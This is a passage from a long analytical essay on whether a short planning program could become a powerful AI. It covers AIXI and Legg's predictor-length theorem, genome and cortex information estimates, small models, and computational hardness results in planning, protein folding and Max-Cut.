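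Hutter bases his claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible on a measure he published with Shane Legg in 2007. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its average reward across all computable worlds, weighting each world by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for that world. AIXI gets the highest possible score because Hutter defined it as the agent that maximises this average.

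A program that does well on average across possible worlds can still do badly in a particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about roads, even though it would do better than Google's driving software at everything else.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some. Leike and Hutter later showed that every agent is Pareto optimal. For any agent, there are computable worlds where its particular choices earn high rewards and all other choices earn low ones, so no other agent can do as well in all of them.

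Their more damaging result concerns the choice of reference machine, the fixed computer that determines how long each program is. Suppose a different machine can encode world C in 1 bit, while A still takes 3 bits and B takes 4. World C now has a probability of 8/11. With ten pulls left, trying the right lever is worth 14 and staying left is still worth 30, and having more pulls doesn't change which is better. Since the left lever gives a reward of 3 in all three worlds, the agent learns nothing by pulling it. It will therefore pull left forever, even if it is in world B.

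Leike and Hutter proved that the full AIXI can get stuck in this way. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward. One such AIXI would predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, worse than tossing a coin. Allowing only machines that can imitate an ordinary one with a short translator doesn't prevent this. If the tiny reward is a thousandth of the maximum, the bad machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

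So a planner may not recover from a bad starting point through experience as a predictor does, because it sees only the results of what it tries, while a predictor sees the data whatever it guesses. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of machine. They have not shown that an ordinary programming language would be a bad choice, and they call the machines in their proofs unnatural, though nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

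One possible fix is to add random experiments. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define an agent called AIQI that takes a random action a small fraction of the time. They prove that if AIQI's hypotheses include the truth about how its own behaviour pays off, it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable reward, which AIXI can't guarantee. But "achievable" means achievable from wherever the agent has ended up. In world C, AIQI would sooner or later pull the right lever and lose everything, and it would then count as optimal because no better reward would be achievable.

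### Outside the world it plans for

AIXI's computation runs outside the world it acts on. It exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with that world, so nothing there can damage its memory or cut off its power. AIXI considers only computable worlds but isn't computable itself, so none of the worlds it considers can contain it or another agent like it.

A real planner would be part of the physical world it has to change, so rivals could spy on its calculations or hack them, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard note. They also cite a proof by Orseau and Ring that if the world can alter an agent's memory, even the simplest agent that acts at random can sometimes outperform the most intelligent agent that doesn't. Hutter points out that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good before it can learn about charging, so it needs some built-in knowledge to survive.

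Theorists have started to fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their world. Genewein and colleagues report that such an agent can consider worlds containing other universal agents.

### Is it just brute force?

A commenter on the essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* complains that AIXItl is "basically brute-force search", and that computer scientists almost never find brute force to be the best method for a real problem. The commenter thinks the optimality proofs work only because they define general problem solving as solving problems nobody knows anything about. The commenter argues that real problems have structure, and that an agent that already knows, for example, the second law of thermodynamics would do better.

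Another commenter replies that AIXI is a definition and doesn't specify a search procedure, and that every search is brute force at some level. A better reply is that AIXI does use structure. Its weights favour simple worlds from the start, and it drops hypotheses as evidence comes in, so it could learn the second law from observation. Hutter gives a related example of a widely used cipher, where an agent has to factor a large number to read a message. The method takes very little information to describe, so AIXI would learn it from few examples, although carrying it out would take an enormous amount of computing.

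The complaint is right about how much computing these programs need, though. Hutter concedes that AIXItl finds its proofs by "blind exhaustive search" and checks every program up to the length limit. Muehlhauser and Hibbard, who think AIXI is worth studying, compare it to an idealised chess computer that considers every possible sequence of moves. Such searches are not a problem if computing is free, but they are close to a decisive objection to running any of these programs as written.

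### What smaller versions have done

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, built the first version that an ordinary computer could run in a reasonable time. It replaces the set of all programs with simple models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. It also samples some futures at random, concentrating on the promising ones, instead of examining them all. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) tests the agent on nine small problems without giving it the rules. They include a maze of four cells, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random, a miniature form of poker, and a version of Pacman that shows it only part of the maze.

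Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of old arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of this agent might do it. In 2015 DeepMind published a single algorithm that learned 49 Atari games. Two members of the AIXI team, Joel Veness and David Silver, worked on it, but it used a neural network and was not designed to approximate AIXI.

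Later theory has also moved away from exhaustive search. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible futures. Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts how much reward each action will bring, without modeling the world. Genewein and colleagues take such results to mean that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. They suggest that training a huge network to predict internet text can be seen as a rough version of Solomonoff induction with limited computing power, and that adding explicit planning would bring it closer to AIXI. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and acknowledge that AIXI theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI.

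Genewein and colleagues also use AIXI as an upper bound. On the Legg-Hutter scale, human-level AI is somewhere in the middle, superintelligence is well above it, and AIXI is at the top. Computable systems can approach AIXI only from below. The bound applies to learning algorithms, so for a fair comparison with a trained language model, AIXI would need the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might score higher on a narrow set of tests. Genewein and colleagues take the bound as a reason to think that intelligence can keep rising with computing power, given the right algorithms.

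They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. The comparison is somewhat generous to AIXI, because engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate the highest efficiency possible between two temperatures. Nobody can compute a Legg-Hutter score exactly, and the score changes with the choice of reference machine, so we can't use AIXI's bound to work out how much any existing system could improve.

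### A short planner exists in principle

Premise 2 is true in principle if computing time is unlimited. The planner also needs a goal that someone has turned into a formula or a reliable reward, a world that a computer could simulate, a sensible reference machine, and hardware that its environment doesn't interfere with. Even with unlimited computing time, AIXI begins with no knowledge of physics and has to learn by acting and observing the results.

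These results don't show that a short program can plan well in a feasible amount of time. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI had reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", but also took seriously the possibility that evolution, through its enormous computing power, had stored something in human genes that no short algorithm could quickly rediscover. If so, Hutter conceded, the important part would still be missing. Legg also proved a limit on how simple a powerful predictor can be if it must be computable at all.

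## Does the planner stay short when computing time is limited?

AIXI can be short because nobody has to run it. A planner that must give an answer has to be computable, and Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a very simple computable program can't learn everything. His theorem covers programs that read a string of bits and predict the next one, with unlimited time and data. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. A program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long.

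The proof uses the fact that, for any predictor, a second program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and from then on guesses that the last bit will repeat. The second program then outputs 101010…, a simple sequence that the predictor gets wrong every time. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor inside it, so every 1,000-bit predictor fails completely on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits or less. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits therefore has to be about a million bits long. The argument also covers predictors that guess at random, because the second program can output whichever bit the predictor rates as less likely.

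Predictors of roughly the minimum length do exist. Legg's example stores a single number of about n bits, the count of programs up to n bits long that go on producing output forever. It runs all programs up to that length until that many of them have output one bit beyond the data, then predicts with one that matches the data. Legg adds that the theorem also covers agents that act for reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring it.

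### Does learning from data get round the theorem?

A neural network gets nearly all of its complexity from data, but that doesn't exempt it from the theorem's limit. The theorem already allows predictors unlimited data, and the limit applies to the program before it receives any.

A better reason to discount the theorem is that it relies on sequences that are too slow to compute in practice. Legg describes one short program that learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, discards those that don't match and predicts with the first one left. Only slower sequences can require a long predictor. If computing time is unlimited, then, the theorem does not stop a short program from learning how bridges and power stations behave. But after 100 bits of data, Legg's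 program may need 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next bit.

The theorem matters again when computing time is limited. Legg points out that the same proof works for measures of complexity that count time, because reversing a guess takes barely longer than making it. Any predictor that can run on a real computer will therefore fail on some sequences that are short to describe and take about as long to compute as its own guesses.

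Encryption illustrates the trade-off between a program's length and its running time. Suppose a standard cipher with a secret 256-bit key generates a stream of bits. A short program could read a few hundred bits, try every key and then predict the rest perfectly, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second could need 4 × 10⁵¹ years. A program with the key built in is 256 bits longer but can start predicting at once. Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, gives both programs about the same score because each missing bit of the key doubles the search time.

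In the worst case, removing b bits from a fast planner multiplies its running time by 2^b. But a learner can usually get the missing bits from data with far less computation, because most of nature is not encrypted, and the way steel bends doesn't depend on what an engineer predicts.

Legg also concludes that mathematics can't discover very powerful predictors. For any consistent set of axioms, no proof can establish that a given program learns every sequence up to complexity n once n passes some limit, probably around 1,000. Legg therefore expects the development of general predictors to become mainly experimental. But a planner can perform well without such a proof.

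### Two hundred lines and a terabyte

A learning algorithm can be short. In February 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete 200-line Python program that trains and runs a small language model. Even at 80 characters a line, that is only 16 kilobytes.

The program has 4,192 weights, which start as random numbers. At each step it takes one name from a list of 32,000 and predicts each letter from the letters before it. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect its error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, it produces plausible new names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

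Efficiency matters when computing time is limited, and Karpathy describes everything that a commercial system adds as "just efficiency". By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (here, a letter), so microgpt performs around 3 million operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At microgpt's speed, that would take some 200 billion years.

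Commercial developers cut the training time to months by using thousands of graphics chips and far longer code. They also feed the model trillions of tokens of filtered text, then train it further on selected conversations and on scored samples of its own answers. Karpathy says none of this changes the core algorithm, but that getting the details wrong can waste millions of dollars of computing. The code is still small compared with the model it produces. A million lines would take about 80 megabytes, while a trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte.

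So a programmer doesn't have to write down what a model will know. But the learning code can't plan on its own, and no amount of training on names will enable microgpt to design a bridge.

A model can also contain less information than its number of weights suggests. Microgpt's weights take up about 34 kilobytes as Python stores them, but anyone could regenerate them from the program, a fixed random starting point and the 1,000 names it used, which together take up about 23 kilobytes. The shortest description of a large model likewise can't be much longer than its training code, its data and a record of the random choices made in training. Someone who kept only that description would have to repeat months of training before the model could answer a question, so a planner that has to answer promptly needs to store what it has learned.

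### How much fits in a genome?

Defenders of a short planner often point to the human genome. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, so it holds two bits. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, for the whole body.

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) assumes that a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections (synapses) each. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits (about 460 terabytes), which is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

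Other ways of counting give different totals. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for places in rat brain tissue where one nerve fibre touches the same branch of another neuron twice. Both synapses have had the same history, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. The differences were small enough to allow at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse. For Zador's 10¹⁴ synapses, that is about 59 terabytes. *On human nanoscale synaptome* gives 4 to 23 petabytes (thousands of terabytes) because it assumes ten times as many synapses and, at the upper end, includes their shapes.

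These figures all measure storage capacity, and a person may have learned much less than their synapses could hold. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains only about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, but those experiments did not cover skills such as walking.

The gap shows that the genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, so it must hold rules for growing a brain that then learns. Those rules need not be simple, since 775 megabytes could hold about 48,000 copies of microgpt. Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* gives a figure of 23 megabytes after removing repeated sequences. That is probably too low, because the best lossless compression programs shrink DNA by only about a fifth. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection is preserving about 8% of the human genome, which would be roughly 60 megabytes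 and still leave room for a great many specialised tricks.

Zador uses the same numbers to argue against a general learner. He reasons that because a colt can walk within hours and spiders hatch ready to hunt, most animal behaviour must come from wiring rules produced by evolution. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules could carry a skill. They gave each neuron in a network a label and trained a much smaller network to predict the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The small network had about 2,000 parameters and generated 600,000 weights for the large one, which recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. On colour photographs, a network generated with 92-fold compression of the weights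 scored 76%, compared with 89% for a fully trained one.

So a compact code can hold a ready-made skill as well as a way of learning. But good results came with compression of hundreds of times at most, and the brain would need tens or hundreds of thousands of times. The rules for digits also didn't help with pictures of clothes. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar compression in networks with internal memory, on two simple tasks.

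### What the genome leaves out

A genome does nothing without a cell to read it. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) points out that a developmental process can rely on a chemical cue that another process or the environment supplies. A count of base pairs would not include this information. Similarly, microgpt's 200 lines can't run without Python, which someone else wrote.

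The genome encodes most of the cell's machinery, and liver cells use much of the same machinery without learning, so it seems unlikely that cells contain a large store of knowledge about how to think. But chemistry folds proteins and moves signals without the genome having to specify how, while a programmer would have to write code for whatever part of this matters. Nobody knows how long that code would be, so 775 megabytes isn't a strict limit on the length of an equivalent computer program.

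Culture is a bigger omission, because engineers depend heavily on what other people have taught them. Byrnes replies that deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created one among themselves. That is good evidence that people can invent some things without copying them, but it doesn't show that they could invent a power station that way. Culture makes little difference to the length of the learning algorithm, because an AI can read the same books, but it greatly affects what the algorithm could do on its own.

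### Is the cortex one algorithm?

In 2025, Byrnes argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His main argument is about the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of around 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections, and that this algorithm accounts for most of human intelligence. No existing simulation of the cortex comes close to human abilities, so he concludes that an important algorithm has not been found yet, and he expects the breakthrough to be sudden.

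Some experiments support him. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online essay, describes how researchers redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed the usual features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. Blind people who navigate by echoes also use parts of the cortex that would otherwise process sight.

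Readers of the essay objected that swapping one sense for another may show only that the sensory areas are interchangeable. They also asked why the same functions appear in the same places in nearly everyone, when a network that starts from random weights ends up arranged differently each time. The essay's author answers that nerves arrive at fixed points and long connections use a lot of resources, so a general learner would develop much the same layout each time.

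Anatomists have found differences between regions of the cortex. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, note that the standard circuit diagram comes from the primary visual cortex, which has unusually dense and distinct layers, and they think other areas are unlikely to share its wiring. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* reports that neurons in the visual and prefrontal cortex differ soon after they form, although other kinds of cell show no strong differences between areas. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* (2026) covers more than three million cells from nine regions and finds that neurons in different regions differ in how they handle calcium and which signal receptors they use.

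Strict uniformity therefore looks wrong. But cells can differ while carrying out the same procedure, much as one program can run with different settings. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* attributes differences in layer thickness to different workloads. It is less successful at explaining differences in how the activity of neurons varies together, and it leaves out the frontal cortex, which seems to do different calculations. That exception matters because planning depends heavily on the frontal cortex. A handful of related algorithms with regional settings would fit the evidence better than a single algorithm, and together they could still be short.

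Byrnes also expects a human-level system to need only about one gaming graphics card. In 2025, the gaming card with the most memory had 32 gigabytes, about 1/1,800 of the 59 terabytes that Bartol's figure implies. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if most of the brain's storage capacity is redundant or unnecessary.

### One core or many parts

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known historical argument for simple methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what people knew about the subject. General methods that could use more computing power later beat those approaches. Sutton singles out search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants programmers to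 write only the methods that can discover those contents, though the essay is sometimes read as saying that minds are simple.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that planning has a compact core, which he calls general-purpose search. It splits a goal into smaller ones and first solves an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed, so it doesn't have to try every option. For example, a driver planning a route might start with the straight-line distance to the destination and ignore the roads. The same shortcuts work for many goals because they depend more on how the world works than on what someone wants. This plausibly explains how a short planner could also be fast. But someone or something still has to learn which shortcuts work, and that knowledge adds to the information the planner must contain.

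Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008, doubts that one insight could supply most of a mind's power. He compares minds to economies and large software systems, which improve through many small tools and pieces of knowledge. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby goes further and denies that any master algorithm exists. Tooby's law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". In his view, evolution built human intelligence by combining many specialized programs with machinery to decide which to use.

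Yudkowsky once held a similar view. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) calls intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and compares its parts to organs such as the heart, whose loss is fatal rather than a slight reduction in efficiency. The paper attributes earlier failures in AI to "physics envy", the hope that one elegant principle would explain everything, and says that standalone tools, including neural networks, can't substitute for a complete mind.

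Later developments have weakened the idea that programmers must build the specialised parts themselves. One training procedure, short enough for Karpathy to fit on a page, now produces systems that translate, write software and prove theorems. Tooby's law holds across all possible worlds, for much the same reason as Legg's theorem, but it is a poor guide to our world, where arithmetic and grammar turn up everywhere. Tooby and Hanson may still be right about the finished product, because the weights of a trained model could well contain thousands of specialised tricks that nobody wrote.

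This suggests a reply to Byrnes, that people have already found the simple core with deep learning. One critic observes that several designs quite unlike the transformer (the standard design for language models), such as Mamba and RWKV, now roughly match it without clearly surpassing it. If very different designs perform about equally well, design probably isn't what limits them, and most further gains should come from scale. Another reader answers that these designs also share an overall approach, so they could share its limits. Their similar performance is evidence against a better design of the same general kind, but much weaker evidence against a different way of learning, which is what Byrnes expects.

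### What small models can do

Experiments in 2025 showed that surprisingly small networks can do some kinds of reasoning. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung trained a network with 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, and beat several language models of the time that were more than ten thousand times larger. But the network can't read or write a sentence, and each kind of puzzle needed a separately trained version.

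VibeThinker, a language model from the Chinese company Weibo, has 1.5 billion weights. On the 2025 problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, it scored 74%, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1, which has over 400 times as many weights and came out that January. On graduate-level science questions, which need more factual knowledge, it scored about 47% against R1's 71%. This fits the idea that reasoning skill takes fewer weights to store than knowledge does. The small model still needed a lot of training, however, because Weibo started from a model that Alibaba had already trained on a huge body of mathematical text, some of it written by larger models. That model scored about 4% on the same competition. Weibo's further training did not change the number of weights, so the whole gain came from better data and training.

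Code around a model can matter nearly as much. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid test, for about 80 cents each. The company Poetiq wrote a program that has the model propose a solution, check it against the examples and try again. This raised the score to 54% with the same weights, but the cost rose to about $31 per puzzle, so some of the improvement came from letting the model run for much longer.

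## Are engineering problems too hard to compute?

A trained planner might know a great deal about steel, cells and electricity and still fail, because working out what to do could take more steps than any computer can perform. Theorists have proved that several tasks close to the heart of engineering are hard in this sense, and some critics conclude that even a very capable AI would get little further than people do. Premise 4 denies this. (It also denies that engineering needs too much experiment, which is a separate problem.)

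### What theorists have proved

In 1994 Tom Bylander studied a very simple kind of planning, in which the world is a list of facts, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Nothing happens by chance and the planner knows everything. Bylander proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from a given start to a given goal, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

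Proofs of this kind work by translation. Take the formula

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C) and (not A or B or not C)

The problem is to make each letter true or false so that all three brackets come out true. It can become a job in a chemical plant with three valves and three inspectors:

- Each valve starts out unset. A worker can open it or shut it, but only once. Opening valve A means making A true, and shutting it means making A false.
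- The first inspector signs a form if valve A, B or C is open. The second signs if A is shut, B is shut or C is open. The third signs if A is shut, B is open or C is shut.
- The goal is to have three signed forms.

One plan is to shut A, open B and shut C. The first inspector then signs because B is open, and the other two sign because A is shut. Any successful plan gives a solution to the formula, and vice versa.

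A computer can use the same recipe to turn a formula with 1,000 letters and 4,000 brackets into a job with 14,000 possible actions in a moment. A planner that was fast on every job could therefore solve every such formula quickly. Solving these formulas is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard, so planning is NP-hard too.

Planning is probably harder still, because some jobs have no short plan. Suppose a row of 60 switches starts with all of them off. A switch will turn on only if every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. Turning on the whole row takes 2⁶⁰ − 1 moves, or about 37 billion years at one move a second. But an engineer would have no use for such a plan, and if the planner only has to find plans with a reasonable number of steps, the problem is in NP again.

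Planning is even harder when some information is hidden. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that when actions have uncertain results and the planner sees only part of the world, choosing the best strategy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether some strategy would reach the goal with more than a given probability. But if later rewards count for less, a planner can get as close as it likes to the best result by looking far enough ahead and ignoring everything after that.

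Three other theorems concern molecules:

- **Folding.** Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton (1998) treated a protein as a chain of two kinds of bead on a cubic grid, where one kind avoids water. The best fold puts as many pairs of water-avoiding beads as possible next to each other. Finding it is NP-hard.
- **Design.** Niles Pierce and Erik Winfree (2002) fixed the backbone of a protein and allowed a list of possible side chains at each position, with a known energy for every pair. Finding the combination with the lowest total energy is NP-hard.
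- **Chemistry.** Density functional theory, the most widely used way of calculating the properties of materials, works from how thickly electrons are spread at each point. A universal formula for the energy exists, but nobody knows a usable form of it. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete (2009) proved that an efficient way of evaluating it would solve QMA-hard problems. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, so even quantum computers probably can't evaluate the formula in every case.

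### From hard problems to weak AI

Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument that such theorems would keep AI weak. It has eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Anyone can solve a task of this kind only when it is small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than other agents do.
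4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AIs will have only small consequences overall.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist whom Gwern cites, used this argument against the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself. His example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still struggle because the computation they need rises so steeply with the size of the molecule. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made a similar argument from mathematics and held that people who work on the hardest problems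 will never run out of work. Gwern replies that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same way, yet computers beat the best players at both.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the steps but thinks each of the first five is doubtful or false. Steps 4 and 5 depend on what rivals do with a small advantage, so the theorems are mainly relevant to steps 1 to 3.

### Are ordinary cases hard?

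The theorems above are all worst-case results. They concern methods that solve every instance exactly, and a problem can be NP-hard even if only a few of its instances are hard. Gwern's example is Quicksort, a popular method of sorting lists. Its worst-case running time grows with the square of the list's length, while merge sort's grows much more slowly. Programmers often choose Quicksort anyway because it is usually faster.

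Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is a better test because the problem is NP-hard. Gwern cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities, more than three times as many as in the Swedish tour. The "cities" were connection points on a custom computer chip, and William Cook and colleagues proved in 2006 that the tour was the shortest possible.

They did it by letting the program use any fraction of a link between cities, not just whole links, provided the fractions at each city add up to two. Linear programming, a standard technique, quickly finds the shortest arrangement of this kind, and no real tour can be shorter. The arrangement usually isn't a real tour (it may be several separate loops, for example), so the program adds a rule that every real tour obeys and this arrangement breaks, then solves the problem again. Each new rule can raise the minimum. If the program runs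 out of useful rules, it picks a link and considers separately the tours that use it and the tours that don't. Once the minimum reaches the length of the best known tour, the program has proved that no tour is shorter.

Programs that solve logical formulas, known as SAT solvers, also avoid trying every possibility. A solver guesses the value of one letter and works out what must follow. If it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it and adds a bracket to the formula that forbids that combination. One failure can then rule out billions of other combinations. Engineers also run the valve example in reverse, turning a planning job with a limited number of steps into a formula, giving it to a SAT solver and reading the plan off the answer. Gwern reports that such formulas can have millions of letters and brackets, and that people routinely use SAT solvers in computer security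 and theorem proving.

These successes refute step 2 as Gwern states it, since 85,900 cities is not a small case. They don't show that every practical case is easy, because people tend to publish the cases they solved, and solvers still fail on some formulas from industry.

Protein folding is probably the clearest example of a hardness theorem that mattered less than it seemed to. In a blind contest in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of about two thirds of the proteins roughly as accurately as an experiment would have measured them. Berger and Leighton's theorem is still true, but the hardest chains on their grid are unlikely to resemble anything in a cell. Natural proteins fold by themselves, often in less than a second. A molecule whose best shape was very hard to find would probably get stuck before reaching it, and evolution would tend to discard such molecules. AlphaFold's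 success is evidence that the shapes of natural proteins aren't too hard to compute, but much weaker evidence that experiments are unnecessary, because it learned from around 170,000 structures that experimenters had already measured.

Similar reasoning applies to the theorem about electrons. A material that can't reach its lowest-energy state in a reasonable time won't be in that state when an engineer uses it. Chemists rely on approximate formulas, which work well for many substances but poorly for some properties, including the band gaps of semiconductors.

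### How good is good enough?

Engineers rarely need the best possible answer. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that researchers knew by 2007 to be within 0.0474% of the shortest. The tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so a perfect one would save at most about 3,600 kilometres. Finding that last improvement can take an enormous amount of computing. Eurasia Review recommends that planning systems report how far each plan might be from the best possible one.

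Chip layout works in much the same way. Arranging components to minimise the length of wire between them is NP-hard, but manufacturers sell chips with more than 100 billion transistors. A typical layout program treats the wires as springs that pull the components into rough positions. It then moves the components into neat rows and swaps neighbours for as long as this helps. Nobody knows how far the result is from the best possible layout, but a chip can go on sale if it meets its speed and power targets.

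Approximation has limits too, and theorists can calculate some of them exactly. In the Max-Cut problem, someone has to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Tossing a coin for each node puts half the links across the divide on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method:

1. Give each node an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A link between two arrows at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.
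2. Turn the arrows to make the total score as high as possible. A computer can do this efficiently by semidefinite programming. The total is at least as high as the number of links in the best real division, because a real division is the special case where all the arrows lie along one line.
3. Slice the space in half through the centre at random, and put the nodes whose arrows fall on the same side in the same group. The chance that the slice separates two arrows is θ/π.

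θ/π is always at least 0.878 times (1 − cos θ)/2, and it comes closest to this limit at an angle of about 134 degrees. On average, therefore, the method finds at least 87.8% as many links as the best division has.

For years nobody knew whether a cleverer method could promise more. The answer depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles where each rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. If some solution obeys all the rules, a computer can find one easily by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard if even a few rules must fail. With enough possible values per variable, it would be NP-hard to tell puzzles where some solution obeys 99% of the rules from puzzles where no solution obeys more than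 1%. (Khot's version covers any such pair of percentages, however extreme.)

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the theorem makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on a range of optimisation problems. For Max-Cut, Khot and three colleagues had shown in 2004 that the conjecture would make 0.878 of the optimum the limit. So unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee 88% of the best possible cut on every network.

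The theorem is still about worst cases, and results on ordinary networks can be very different. Any fast method would have to fall short of 88% on some network, but perhaps not on one that anybody wants to divide. For instance, a fast method finds the best division of any network that can be drawn on paper without links crossing.

Randomness helps less than approximation. The coin toss is useful for Max-Cut. A common random test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so running it 40 times reduces the chance of a mistake to less than one in 10²⁴. Gwern remarks that, as the test is repeated, a hardware error caused by a cosmic ray soon becomes more likely than a mistake by the test. But most theorists expect that randomness can't make NP-hard problems easy.

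### Choosing an easier problem

An engineer can also avoid a hard problem by changing the design. Chip designers build circuits from a small set of standard parts that settle firmly at 0 or 1, and they use a clock to keep the parts in step, so nobody has to predict how 100 billion arbitrarily connected transistors would behave. Bridge builders likewise use trusses whose forces they can calculate by hand. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which may navigate worse than people but don't need to navigate well if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

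Protein design shows how much this freedom helps. A year after Pierce and Winfree's theorem, Brian Kuhlman and colleagues in David Baker's laboratory in Seattle designed Top7, a protein of 93 units with a shape that nobody had seen in nature. Their program made random changes to the side chains, mostly kept those that lowered the energy, and then adjusted the backbone to fit them. In Pierce and Winfree's problem, the backbone is fixed and the solution must have the lowest possible energy. Kuhlman's team didn't have to meet either condition, and the real protein folded almost exactly as they had planned.

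So a planner designing a self-copying solar factory can look for one that is easy to analyse. The factory might be heavier or slower than the best possible one, but its copies would still fill the desert. This approach works much less well when the planner can't choose the problem. A doctor can't swap a patient's metabolism for a simpler one, but can favour treatments with predictable effects. Of the goals that defenders of the argument mention, curing a patient is more likely to be hindered by computational hardness than building things from scratch.

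### What a million times more computing buys

According to step 3, the best agent solves only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Whether this is true depends on how fast the running time grows. The table compares two planners that use the same method, one with a million times the computing power of the other.

| Running time grows as | Example | Largest case the stronger planner can solve |
|---|---|---|
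| n² | The fastest and crudest chemistry methods, according to Naam | 1,000 times larger |
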